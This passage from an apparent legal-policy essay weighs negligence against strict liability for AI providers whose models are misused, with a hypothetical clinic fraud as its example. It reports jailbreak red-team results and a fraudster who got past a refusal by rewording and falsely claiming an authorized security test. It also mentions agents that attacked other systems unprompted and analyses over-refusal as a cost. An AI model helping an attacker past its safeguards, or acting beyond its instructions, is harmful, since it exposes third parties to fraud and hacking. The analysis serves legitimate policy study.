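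Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break an earlier prototype, offering prizes of up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten forbidden questions in detail. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had found a jailbreak that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused many more requests than the later version, and the 0.38-point figure is for the later version. An expert witness who presented both results as evidence about one system would be wrong.

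A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a successor, also from Anthropic, that needs much less computing. It judges each answer together with the request that prompted it. A light first check covers every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger check. Much of the reduction in computing comes from classifiers that read signals the model already produces while writing its answer. The system flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic and used a fortieth of the computing of the team's first design. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no jailbreak got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model.

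An improvement of that size can change the result of the Hand formula. Suppose a provider answers 10 billion requests a year and spends $500 million on computing. Each refusal of a legitimate request costs the user $1, and filters would prevent $50 million of harm a year. The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Filter system | Extra computing | Blocked requests | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|
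| 2025 | 118.5 | 38 | 156.5 |
| 2026 | about 4.5 | 5 | about 9.5 |

The computing figure for 2026 is an estimate. The team's first design cost about 50 percent more than the older type of system, and the final design cost a fortieth as much as the first, or roughly 0.9 percent of the provider's computing bill. The middle column is probably too high for both years because some of the blocked requests were real attacks. On these numbers, a provider that ran no filters in either year was taking reasonable care in 2025 but not in 2026.

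A court should be cautious about applying these results elsewhere. Anthropic's own staff produced them, and Sharma and colleagues withheld some details to protect the system. The tests also concerned weapons, not fraud. Few people have a good reason to ask for detailed instructions on making a chemical weapon, while security engineers routinely ask questions like the fraudster's. A filter for hacking requests would probably block more legitimate work to give the same protection.

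Some of the comparisons rest on very few events. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 test queries against the older type of filter and 2 in 226,000 against their first new design. At the older filter's rate, the new design would have shown about four, so part of the improvement could be luck. Experts outside the prize program also broke an intermediate version, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

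Percentages can also mislead a jury. If a filter stops 95 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries twenty times has a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once. If the provider closes the account after five failures, the chance falls to 23 percent. Real attempts are not independent, but the comparison shows why a provider with a good filter can still be careless about accounts. The clinic's fraudster, for example, was able to keep trying after a refusal.

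The time needed to get past a safeguard may be a more useful measure, because it gives the jury some idea of what sort of attacker the safeguard stops. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around the first model's biological-misuse safeguards and more than seven hours for the second's. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every question despite the older filters took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' estimates.

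A skilled thief who expects to steal a million dollars would find it worth spending 27 hours finding a jailbreak, and an unskilled thief can use one that somebody else has shared. The time a provider takes to fix a known weakness may therefore matter as much as the time it took to discover.

Jailbreaks can also make a model's help worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and 32.3 percent with the other. A provider could argue that its safeguards reduced the harm even when they failed to prevent it, but the drop varied too much for a provider to count on it.

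### When attackers can use another model

P × L should exclude harm that misusers would cause anyway with another model. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's April 2026 prediction that Chinese open-source models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. As such abilities spread, a safeguard on any single hosted model prevents less harm.

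Ramakrishnan goes further, arguing that once powerful hacking models are common, it might often be right to publish the parameters of another one, because defenders could gain more from it than attackers. He concedes that nobody yet knows how AI will affect the balance between attack and defense.

A provider should not win just by pointing out that open-weight models exist. Clark's prediction implies a period in which attackers have no open model of equal ability. A fraudster who needs AI because he cannot hack may also struggle to install an open model and remove its safeguards, at least until someone offers him a ready-made tool. After a refusal, the clinic's fraudster reworded his request instead of leaving, which is some evidence that he found the alternatives less attractive.

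If each provider of a hosted model could excuse its weak safeguards by pointing to its rivals' weak safeguards, none would have to improve. A court could avoid this by assuming that the other providers take reasonable care and counting only the substitutes that would still be available, chiefly open-weight models.

When a customer resells access, the provider's filters still screen the buyer's requests, but its identity checks cover the reseller instead of the buyer, and its account monitoring mixes many buyers' requests together. Where resale is common, identity checks are therefore much less useful, though filters remain mostly effective. Victims can also accuse a provider of neglecting to detect resellers.

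Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many blocked attackers switch models, so a court would have to rely on expert opinion. The provider could use that opinion to argue both that the safeguard was not worth its cost and that its absence was not a cause in fact of the harm. The second argument can defeat the claim even if the first fails.

### What other providers do

A jury that cannot measure every cost and benefit may look at what other companies do. Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats lost coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed weather forecasts that would have kept them in port. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in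 adopting a useful device.

Choi (2024) argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that following industry standards does not excuse an AI company if the whole industry takes too little care. The standard of care is also the same for everyone who builds models, from unpaid hobbyists to paid experts, so not knowing a common technique is no defense. But a reasonable developer does not have to adopt cutting-edge research before it is well established in practice.

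Cunningham and colleagues published their cheaper filter in January 2026. A rival that lacked anything similar in February could reasonably say that it was still studying the paper. By the end of the year that excuse would be weaker, especially if other companies had adopted the method. Providers release new models every few weeks or months, while a lawsuit can take years, so the jury would have to work out what a careful company would have known in a particular month.

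Choi also considers a different test, the customary-care standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers. Professionals are liable under it only if they depart from established practice, and following a respectable minority school of thought is enough to avoid liability. Choi thinks this standard may suit AI better because methods are still changing and companies disagree about them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, acknowledges in its AI risk management framework a lack of agreement on how to measure such risks reliably.

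Customary care would give providers more certainty, but it has a serious weakness in misuse cases because a handful of frontier AI developers, all potential defendants, would set the custom, whereas medical custom comes from hundreds of thousands of practitioners. If none of the developers monitored resold accounts, a provider that ignored resale would meet the standard, and none would gain legal protection by being the first to act.

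One of Ramakrishnan's suggestions to legislatures would have the opposite effect. It would apply when a developer wrongfully causes a catastrophe after leaving out a specific precaution that at least one comparable developer used. If that precaution would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe, the developer would face penalties or extra damages, and its officers and directors would be personally liable. One company's good safeguard would then put pressure on all its competitors. The rule could also tempt companies to keep their safeguards secret or to agree informally not to be the first to adopt new ones.

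### Hindsight and unclear standards

Juries learn about a safeguard only after it has failed. In the clinic case, they would read the fraudster's messages knowing what he was planning, while the provider's monitors saw the same messages among millions of others. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how such knowledge affects judgment in 1995. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Another group, which knew that a flood had happened, judged whether the city had been negligent for not taking the precaution. Three-quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution, but most of the second group found the city negligent.

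Hindsight makes courts too strict on average. Uncertainty about what a court will decide is a separate problem, and it can lead a provider to take too much care or too little. Richard Craswell and John Calfee explain why in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). When the standard is unclear, extra care lowers a defendant's expected payments both by reducing the harm and by improving its chance of winning. The better chance of winning can lead the defendant to spend more on care than is socially worthwhile. But a defendant that might win anyway does not expect to pay for all the harm it causes, so it also has less reason to prevent that harm.

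Suppose a provider has reached the best level of care, where another $1 million of safeguards would prevent only $1 million more harm. Its users still cause $20 million of expected harm, and it has a 50 percent chance of losing in court, so it expects to pay $10 million. If the extra safeguards reduce its chance of losing to 40 percent, it expects to pay 0.4 × $19 million = $7.6 million. Spending $1 million saves it $2.4 million, so it goes beyond the best level.

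Now suppose verdicts are so unpredictable that the same extra $1 million lowers the provider's chance of losing only to 49 percent. Its expected payments fall to 0.49 × $19 million = $9.31 million, which saves $0.69 million, less than the $1 million it spent. For the same reason, it would gain by cutting its safeguards a little. In this example, the provider spends too much if the extra $1 million lowers its chance of losing by more than about 2.6 percentage points, and too little if it lowers it by less.

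AI providers can probably predict how a jury would judge some of their safeguards but not others. Most lawyers would expect a jury to punish a company that ignored three reports of the same jailbreak, so fixing reported weaknesses should greatly improve a provider's chances in court. Nobody can predict what a jury would think of a particular threshold for suspending accounts, so improving that threshold may barely affect the outcome. Providers would then spend heavily on the precautions that are easy to explain in court and too little on the others, even if the others prevent more harm.

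Verdicts may do little to clarify which safeguards count as reasonable, because a jury can find a company negligent without saying which precaution it should have taken. Judges can reduce the uncertainty by ruling early that certain conduct was not a breach. Ramakrishnan recommends that they consider doing so more aggressively in misuse cases.

### The case for negligence and the difficulty of proof

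Ramakrishnan defends negligence mainly because AI brings large benefits to people who do not pay for it. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a digital wallet and steal its contents. Under a general rule of strict liability, the provider would be liable because its model taught the skill, even though the same lessons helped thousands of honest students. Under negligence, a court can take the benefit to those students into account. The argument also applies beyond coding, because a general-purpose model has so many possible misuses that its developer can neither foresee them all nor easily insure against them.

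Some economists and lawyers reply that the law should impose strict liability and subsidize the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan finds this unrealistic. A general subsidy would help the company stay in business without removing its reason to block any answer that might lead to a lawsuit. Only paying for particular useful answers would change that, and no government is likely to administer such payments.

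Ramakrishnan also argues that victims who must prove carelessness have to investigate what the company knew and decided, and that their findings can damage its reputation. He cites research suggesting that this damage deters companies more than the money they lose. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California suit over a teenager's suicide, gives an idea of what such an investigation can produce. The family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch a model before Google did. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly.

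Choi favors negligence for a related reason. It focuses on how people designed, tested and maintained the model, while other approaches focus on the model itself, which lets engineers distance themselves from the harm. In the clinic case, a jury would ask who read the reports of the jailbreak, what they decided, and how long a repair usually took. Those questions are easier to answer than whether a filter's threshold was correct.

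Victims can answer these questions only with the provider's records and an expert who can interpret them. Providers may keep fewer records as a result. Independent experts may also be scarce. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent organizations that test models depend on the big AI companies for access and employ their former staff, who may still own shares in those companies. Choi's customary-care standard would make this worse, because the experts would have to testify about what the industry normally does.

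Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the victim could reach the jury without other evidence of carelessness, and the jury could infer carelessness from the behavior. In a stronger version, the provider would have to prove that it was careful. The idea resembles *res ipsa loquitur*, the rule that some accidents are themselves evidence of negligence. He offers several definitions of a malfunction: behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, that violates clear expectations of safety, or that goes against the developer's specific intentions.

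The doctrine fits a chatbot that urges a user to commit suicide better than it fits a jailbreak. In the clinic case, the fraudster told the model that the clinic had authorized a security test. A human consultant who believed the same lie would probably not have committed a crime, so the first definition may not help the victims. The definition based on the developer's intentions would cover nearly every jailbreak, because a jailbreak produces help the developer meant to block. But a jailbreak does not by itself show that the provider was careless.

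Courts could limit the inference of carelessness to failures that reasonable safeguards would normally prevent. If an ordinary user got dangerous help within minutes by rewording a refused request, the failure suggests carelessness, and the provider is in the best position to explain it. Victims should have to produce more evidence if the attacker was an expert who needed weeks. Published figures on how long testers take to defeat each system would help judges tell these cases apart. The clinic fraud is near the easy end, since the fraudster had no special tools and succeeded by describing the job differently.

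### What new statutes could add

State laws on frontier AI could supply some of the missing evidence. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, require large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. Neither creates a general right for victims to sue. In SB 53's findings, the legislature states that public safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This finding is not binding, but a judge could cite it when deciding whether a developer owes a duty to strangers.

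Under a rule called negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can automatically prove negligence. Courts usually apply the rule only if the legislature meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm they suffered. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The clinic's patients lost $600,000, so a missed report under SB 53 would probably not automatically prove negligence in their case. Choi notes that following an official standard does not prove reasonable care either, though it can be persuasive.

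The published protocols may help victims more. If a provider has announced that it reviews every reported jailbreak within a week but left three reports unread for two months, victims can use that promise to show what it considered feasible. The promise doesn't set the legal standard, since a company may promise more or less than reasonable care requires. A protocol can also give a careful provider a record to rely on. But companies that expect plaintiffs to quote their protocols will be tempted to write vague ones, and statutes that require a document without specifying its contents allow this. Illinois's SB 315 could provide similar evidence to the extent that it makes providers put their precautions in writing.

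An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Choi welcomed it as a step toward examining developers' conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings. SB 53 kept the emphasis on published plans but dropped the duty of reasonable care.

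The idea of a duty of care returned to Congress in 2026. According to a law firm's summary quoted by Ramakrishnan, one proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would require developers to prevent and mitigate "foreseeable harm to users," and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duty. Because the duty refers to "users," it would leave out the clinic's patients.

Senate negotiators discussed a broader version that September. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), it would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test their products. Regulators could act before anyone was hurt, so developers' incentive to prevent harm would not depend on victims tracing a theft to a model. But Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable,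 the same question that makes the negligence rule hard to apply.

The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Its effect on the clinic's case would depend on whether those laws included state tort law or only statutes such as SB 53. Rozen added that President Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules for AI.

The talks then stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the two parties' lead negotiators, expected no committee action before the November election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the election and the new Congress. Some Democrats have proposed their own plans. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House member's draft bill that would make it easier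 for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers.

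## Choosing which harms call for strict liability

Under strict liability, a court does not have to examine an AI provider's filters, staffing and release decisions, an inquiry that makes negligence suits uncertain. But American courts apply strict liability to only a few kinds of activity, and a legislature that wanted to extend it to AI misuse would have to choose which harms to include.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

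The doctrine descends from *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which the House of Lords made a mill owner pay after water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine, though he had not been careless himself. American judges usually take their tests from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the common law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Second Restatement lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

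The Third Restatement reduces the list to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Blasting meets both, since rock can fly a long way no matter how carefully the crew sets the charge. Driving kills far more people, but it fails the common-usage test because nearly everyone drives or rides in cars.

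A victim of AI misuse would have trouble with both requirements. Someone who uses a model to steal is not taking reasonable care, and most of the harm from misuse would disappear if all users did. Whether the activity is in common usage depends on how the judge describes it, because only a handful of companies train frontier models but millions of people use them. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread to many more developers, including foreign ones, which would make it harder to call even the training of models with those abilities uncommon.

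Courts have also generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court held that the danger must be inherent in the activity and not arise from improper use. The Third Restatement makes the same point about guns, whose sale is not dangerous in the way misusing them is. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to hold a chemical maker strictly liable for shipping a toxic liquid that leaked from a rail car near Chicago. The judges thought that carelessness with the car had caused the leak, and that negligence law could deal with it.

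The distinction between users and sellers makes economic sense where the seller loses control at the sale. The person holding the dynamite decides where and when to set it off, so making that person liable affects those decisions directly, whereas a seller can only raise the price for everyone. A hosted model, however, runs on its provider's machines and produces each answer there, so the provider is more like a contractor who sets off charges on strangers' instructions than a shop that sells dynamite. No court has settled whether the resemblance is close enough, and the argument does not apply to the developer of an open-weight model that runs on someone else's computer.

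### What Weil expects strict liability to do

Weil, a law professor, wants the law to impose strict liability for developing advanced AI models, as it does for blasting or keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines someone jailbreaking a new OpenAI model to run an enormous internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably escape negligence liability if it had done the usual training and testing, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

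Under strict liability, the scam's victims would not have to identify a precaution that OpenAI failed to take, and OpenAI would have to treat harm its safeguards could not stop as a business cost.

Weil (2025) also argues, in *The Case for AI Liability*, that strict liability would give companies a reason to take precautions no court has considered, such as changes to a system's basic architecture, research into how models work internally, and a long period of use inside the company before release. A jury would rarely call a company careless for omitting one of these, but a strictly liable company would gain from any that prevented enough harm, as the provider did with the New safeguard in the earlier example. Weil admits that companies would still do too little safety research, and that some might move to countries with weaker rules, which could make judgments against them hard to enforce.

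His remaining argument is about how much of a risky activity people undertake, which economists call the activity level. A truck driver might take a long route to the grocery store because the scenery is nicer. The longer trip endangers more pedestrians, but hardly any judge would let a jury call it negligent if he drove carefully. If drivers were strictly liable for accidents, he would have to weigh the scenery against the added risk. For an AI provider, the equivalent decision is how widely to offer an ability.

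Suppose a provider lets verified security firms use a model that can carry out a whole network intrusion without help, and is considering opening the service to every paying customer. Even with the best safeguards available, this would add $12 million a year in harm from misuse and $8 million a year to the provider's profits. Assume for now that nobody else gains, so society would lose $4 million a year. If the provider faced only a negligence rule and the court considered only its safeguards, it would open the service and keep the $8 million. Under strict liability, it would keep access restricted if it expected to pay for all the harm.

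Ramakrishnan denies that negligence is so limited. He argues that the same decision to release a risky model can be described as too much activity or as too little care, and that judges don't have to choose the description that lets the defendant off. He accepts that judges often dismiss claims such as the one against the truck driver, partly out of deference to ordinary social norms. But he doubts that any norm permits a company to release a dangerous model on the ground that nobody could have made it safe, and he thinks a company that argued this would invite punitive damages. He found no case over a model's dangerous misbehavior in which an AI developer had used this defense. The defendants all said that they had taken reasonable precautions.

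That evidence is weaker for misuse, because the cases he examined concern models that behaved badly on their own. A provider sued over a jailbreak would be much more comfortable telling a jury that no known safeguard stops every attacker, since government testers have found the same thing and someone else committed the wrong. Judges might also consider it normal to offer a useful tool that a few customers abuse, just as they consider it normal to sell cars. Weil's activity-level argument therefore seems stronger for misuse than Ramakrishnan allows, at least where a provider could have limited access to a single dangerous ability.

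Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that is narrower than his theory. It would make developers liable without proof of carelessness when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, but only if the victim shows that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The clinic's fraudster intended the conduct, so the bill would leave the clinic and its patients with a negligence claim.

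### Benefits that providers do not collect

Ramakrishnan's main objection, which his coding tutor example illustrates, is that AI helps many people who do not pay its provider. He also imagines a model that makes sending email much more efficient, which lets a malware seller reach many more computers. In another example, a university carelessly retrains a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient. He thinks almost no court would hold the original developer liable in these cases, but a general rule of strict liability would.

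Strict liability would also affect how models answer individual questions. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever a user harms himself with the answer, it will train the model to refuse too often. The rule might also push companies away from the general public and toward business customers, who may be equally profitable and pose less risk. He points to vaccines as a precedent, since the risk of lawsuits probably drove some makers out of a very valuable business.

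Weil replies that if AI's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for both. That holds when the people who benefit are customers, but not when they are strangers. Suppose, in the last example, that opening the intrusion service to everyone would also let small companies find and repair flaws, and that this would save other people $10 million a year. Society would now gain $6 million (8 + 10 − 12) from opening the service, and would gain whenever the benefit to strangers exceeded $4 million. The strictly liable provider would still keep the service restricted, because it would earn $8 million and pay $12 million. Negligence would give the right result here and the wrong one in the original example.

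The rules differ less in effect when the enforcement rate is low. A strictly liable provider opens the service whenever it expects to pay for less than two-thirds (8/12) of the harm. If victims recovered for half of the harm, the provider would open the service whether or not strangers benefited, so strict liability would not prevent the harmful decision or block the useful one.

Some economists, including Shavell, would keep strict liability and separately subsidize activities that have benefits for outsiders. In a 2018 article that Ramakrishnan quotes, Shavell argues that the law was mistaken to confine strict liability to uncommon activities. Weil also favors subsidies, such as grants, tax credits or prizes, for the kinds of AI development that produce these benefits.

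In the example, this works only if the subsidy depends on opening the service. An unconditional $5 million grant would not change the provider's decision, because opening the service would still lose it $4 million. A $5 million payment for opening the service would turn that loss into a $1 million profit. The government needs to know only that strangers gain more than $4 million, and it can leave estimating the risk to the provider, which knows more about it. A jury deciding a negligence case would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, so Shavell's approach has an advantage when the decision is large and easy to identify, such as whether to fund access for small firms or hospitals.

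For questions about medicine doses, Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument, because no government is likely to pay for individual answers. But his objection to strict liability is much weaker against a rule limited to a few dangerous abilities, which is closer to what Weil proposes. Weil borrows from the law on blasting and keeping tigers, where strict liability covers only foreseeable harms that arise from the activity's inherent danger. It would not cover a flood of malicious emails, because writing emails quickly is not abnormally dangerous.

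### Drawing the line around dangerous abilities

Ramakrishnan considers this narrower rule and doubts that anyone can define its limits. He agrees that the ability to design new pathogens is abnormally dangerous. But if the ability to carry out a long cyberattack on infrastructure that kills thousands of people also qualifies, a court must decide whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code does too, and then the ability to find flaws in simple code. These abilities differ only in how much risk they create, and courts already use negligence law to judge whether a release was worth the risk.

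The clinic case shows the difficulty. The fraudster needed help finding an unpatched flaw on an old server, one of the less advanced things a hacking model can do. A strict liability rule broad enough to cover that help would also cover much everyday security work, while a rule limited to the most dangerous abilities would leave out the clinic case and most of the thefts and frauds that people commit with AI.

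Legislatures often draw somewhat arbitrary lines, and a statute does not need a philosophical distinction between sophisticated and simple code. The practical objection is that providers would change their products to avoid liability. A company might split one dangerous service into several tools that each fall just outside the definition, or withhold a useful ability that falls just inside it. Definitions would also become outdated quickly. If dangerous abilities spread as Ramakrishnan expects, a provider could be strictly liable for an ability that attackers could get anywhere.

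### The ARCH Act

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill that avoids most of this problem by sorting cases according to how much harm occurred. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a draft for state legislatures. It declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity, so a judge would not have to apply the Restatement tests. The developer is then strictly liable for "catastrophic harm," which the bill defines in four ways:

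- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage in total over twelve months.

The deaths and injuries may come from one event or from everything a single developer's models do within twelve months. The developer cannot defend itself by proving that it took care, or by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a short explanation of the bill, uses help with a bioweapon as its example. It defends imposing liability without any inquiry into fault by arguing that outsiders cannot get the evidence of carelessness held in developers' laboratories.

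The bill applies to developers that have done a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations and that control a frontier model. The draft puts the number in square brackets so that each legislature can choose its own. The explanation describes it as a threshold for models, but the bill applies it to developers. A company that has trained one very large model would therefore also be liable for a smaller one, provided that the smaller model could cause catastrophic harm, which should be easy to prove after a catastrophe.

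All the frontier developers in the "chain of development" are jointly and severally liable, so a victim may collect the whole amount from any of them. The chain includes the developer of the original model and any frontier developer that later retrained it. (A separate clause covers open-weight releases.) The developers can divide the cost among themselves in proportion to how much each contributed to causing the harm. A company that licenses its model to another frontier developer would therefore have a strong reason to choose its partner carefully. It could not reduce its own share by showing that it had taken care, because the bill does not list care as a reason for a reduction.

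The bill exempts companies that only use, resell or build products on the model, though victims can still sue them under other laws. It also voids any contract that requires these companies to reimburse the developer. This protects a small software firm from terms it had no power to negotiate. But the developer could not, by contract, make a reseller pay for failing to check its customers, so it would have to rely on demanding checks and cutting off resellers that skip them.

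Strict liability would give a provider a financial reason to reduce the chance of very large disasters. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that somebody will use a provider's model to shut down a regional power grid, causing $5 billion of harm. If the provider could pay that much, its expected liability would be $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year and halves the chance would cut that by $50 million, so the provider would buy it even if no rival used it and no court had considered it. The provider would then compare the remaining $50 million of expected liability with its earnings from the ability that makes the attack possible, and might restrict access to that ability or remove it. Weil wants liability to have these effects.

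The bill also gives providers little reason to refuse ordinary requests. The chance that one programming lesson will lead to a billion-dollar disaster is tiny, so the coding tutor would hardly be affected. Over-refusal would mainly harm people who work with pathogens or industrial control systems. Their research might prevent disasters, and the bill does not reward providers for helping them.

The clinic would get nothing under the ARCH Act. Its losses and its patients' losses total a thousandth of the property threshold, and stolen money might not count as property damage at all. The clinic's disrupted billing server is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, although an attack that closed a city's hospitals probably would. The bill leaves other claims intact, so the clinic would have to rely on ordinary negligence.

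Adding up property damage over twelve months helps less than it seems to. Even if stolen money counts and the total includes every theft committed with one provider's models, it would take more than a thousand thefts like the clinic's to reach $1 billion. A provider whose users committed 600 would owe nothing under the bill, so preventing 100 of them would not reduce its liability. If its users were on course to commit 1,001, preventing two would save it about a billion dollars. To recover under the bill, a patient who lost $2,000 would need evidence about a thousand other crimes, most of which nobody had connected with AI. The bill's main benefit against ordinary fraud would therefore be indirect, because account monitoring installed to catch people planning an attack on a power grid might also catch the clinic's fraudster.

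### The Senate proposal of September 2026

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several senators from both parties pressed for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused. Much of the hearing concerned agents that had attacked other companies' systems without being told to. But a witness from the industrial security firm Dragos described a case of misuse. A model guided an attacker into a water utility's control network, and the attacker tried more than 2,800 logins.

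At the hearing, the chairman, Republican Josh Hawley, used language that sounded like strict liability, saying "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. According to the same article, Hawley had announced a narrower bill that would make companies liable for "reckless design" and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, is harder to prove than negligence.

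The AI Agent Accountability Act, introduced by Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, seems to hold AI developers to a negligence standard rather than strict liability. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a report from Taiwan, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of it. Recklessness appears only in the rule for operators, who would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage. Under the developer rule as the report describes it, a provider with reasonable safeguards would not be liable.

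The clinic might still benefit if the coding assistant counted as an agent, because under a federal claim it might not have to show that the provider owed it a duty under state law. It would still have to prove that the safeguards were unreasonable. The effect of the criminal penalties is more doubtful. 葉 reports Murphy's view that executives could go to prison if their companies' products cause damage. An executive who could be jailed over a misjudged safeguard, but who gains little from a helpful answer, would tend to approve far more refusals than even a strictly liable company would want. Congress could reduce this problem by keeping the reasonableness standard for civil suits and requiring recklessness for criminal convictions.

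The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts proposed in the House in October, focuses on making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It could raise the enforcement rate under either strict liability or a reasonable-care rule.

### What refund rules did to bank fraud

Banks offer the best available test of strict liability for failing to stop a criminal. Thieves get past banks' safeguards as jailbreakers get past a provider's, and countries have differed over who bears the loss. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 makes banks refund most unauthorized electronic transfers, however good their security was. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days normally loses at most $50. A bank that claims the customer authorized the payment has to prove it.

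British banks used to be in a much stronger position than American banks when customers disputed cash-machine withdrawals. They often replied that their systems could not be wrong and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. In the 1990s a court convicted John Munden, a police officer, of attempted fraud after he disputed several withdrawals, and he had to appeal to clear his name. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who studied such cases, concluded in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that the British rule had made banks careless and led to an epidemic of fraud. American banks spent less on security but spent the money more effectively, and suffered much less fraud.

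Anderson's comparison supports the claim that strict liability leads companies to look for precautions that work. It is not a controlled experiment, because the two countries' banks also differed in size, technology and the criminals they faced. The British rule was weaker than a negligence rule, since customers could almost never get the evidence to show that a bank was at fault. The comparison shows the value of moving the burden of proof to the company that holds the records, which a negligence rule could also do.

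Britain later required banks to refund unauthorized payments, and in October 2024 it went further than the United States. Customers can now usually get refunds for payments that a criminal tricked them into making, such as a transfer to a fake investment fund. The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule, capped refunds at £85,000 per claim and split the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks. A bank may refuse if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. Receiving banks had previously paid little, and the rule gave them a reason to look for accounts that criminals open to collect stolen money.

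Refunds have increased. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that victims of these scams got back 62 percent of their losses in 2023. The regulator found that banks returned 86 percent of the money in claims the new rule covered in its first three months. The figures are not fully comparable, because the earlier one includes scams that the rule would exclude.

It is much less clear that the rule prevented fraud. The table uses UK Finance's figures for payments that customers were tricked into making.

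| Period compared | Change in cases | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | −20% | −2% |
| First half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | −8% | +12% |

The rule applied only to the last twelve weeks of 2024, so the first row mostly reflects the period before it, when cases were already falling quickly. In the first half of 2025, with the rule fully in force, cases fell more slowly and losses rose to £257.5 million, largely because of investment scams. Mandatory refunds therefore did not bring a quick fall in losses, though these figures cannot show what would have happened without the rule. Victims may report more scams when they expect a refund, and many large banks had been refunding some customers under a voluntary code since 2019, so the new law changed those banks' incentives less than it would have otherwise.

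Banks also have advantages that AI providers lack. A bank knows the amount of each payment, when it left and which account received it, and the victim knows which bank to ask for a refund, so the enforcement rate should be high. Even so, the banks needed more time to investigate suspicious payments, and in October 2024 the government changed the law to let them delay such payments by up to 72 hours longer. These delays also affect customers making genuine payments, much as over-refusal affects honest users of a model.

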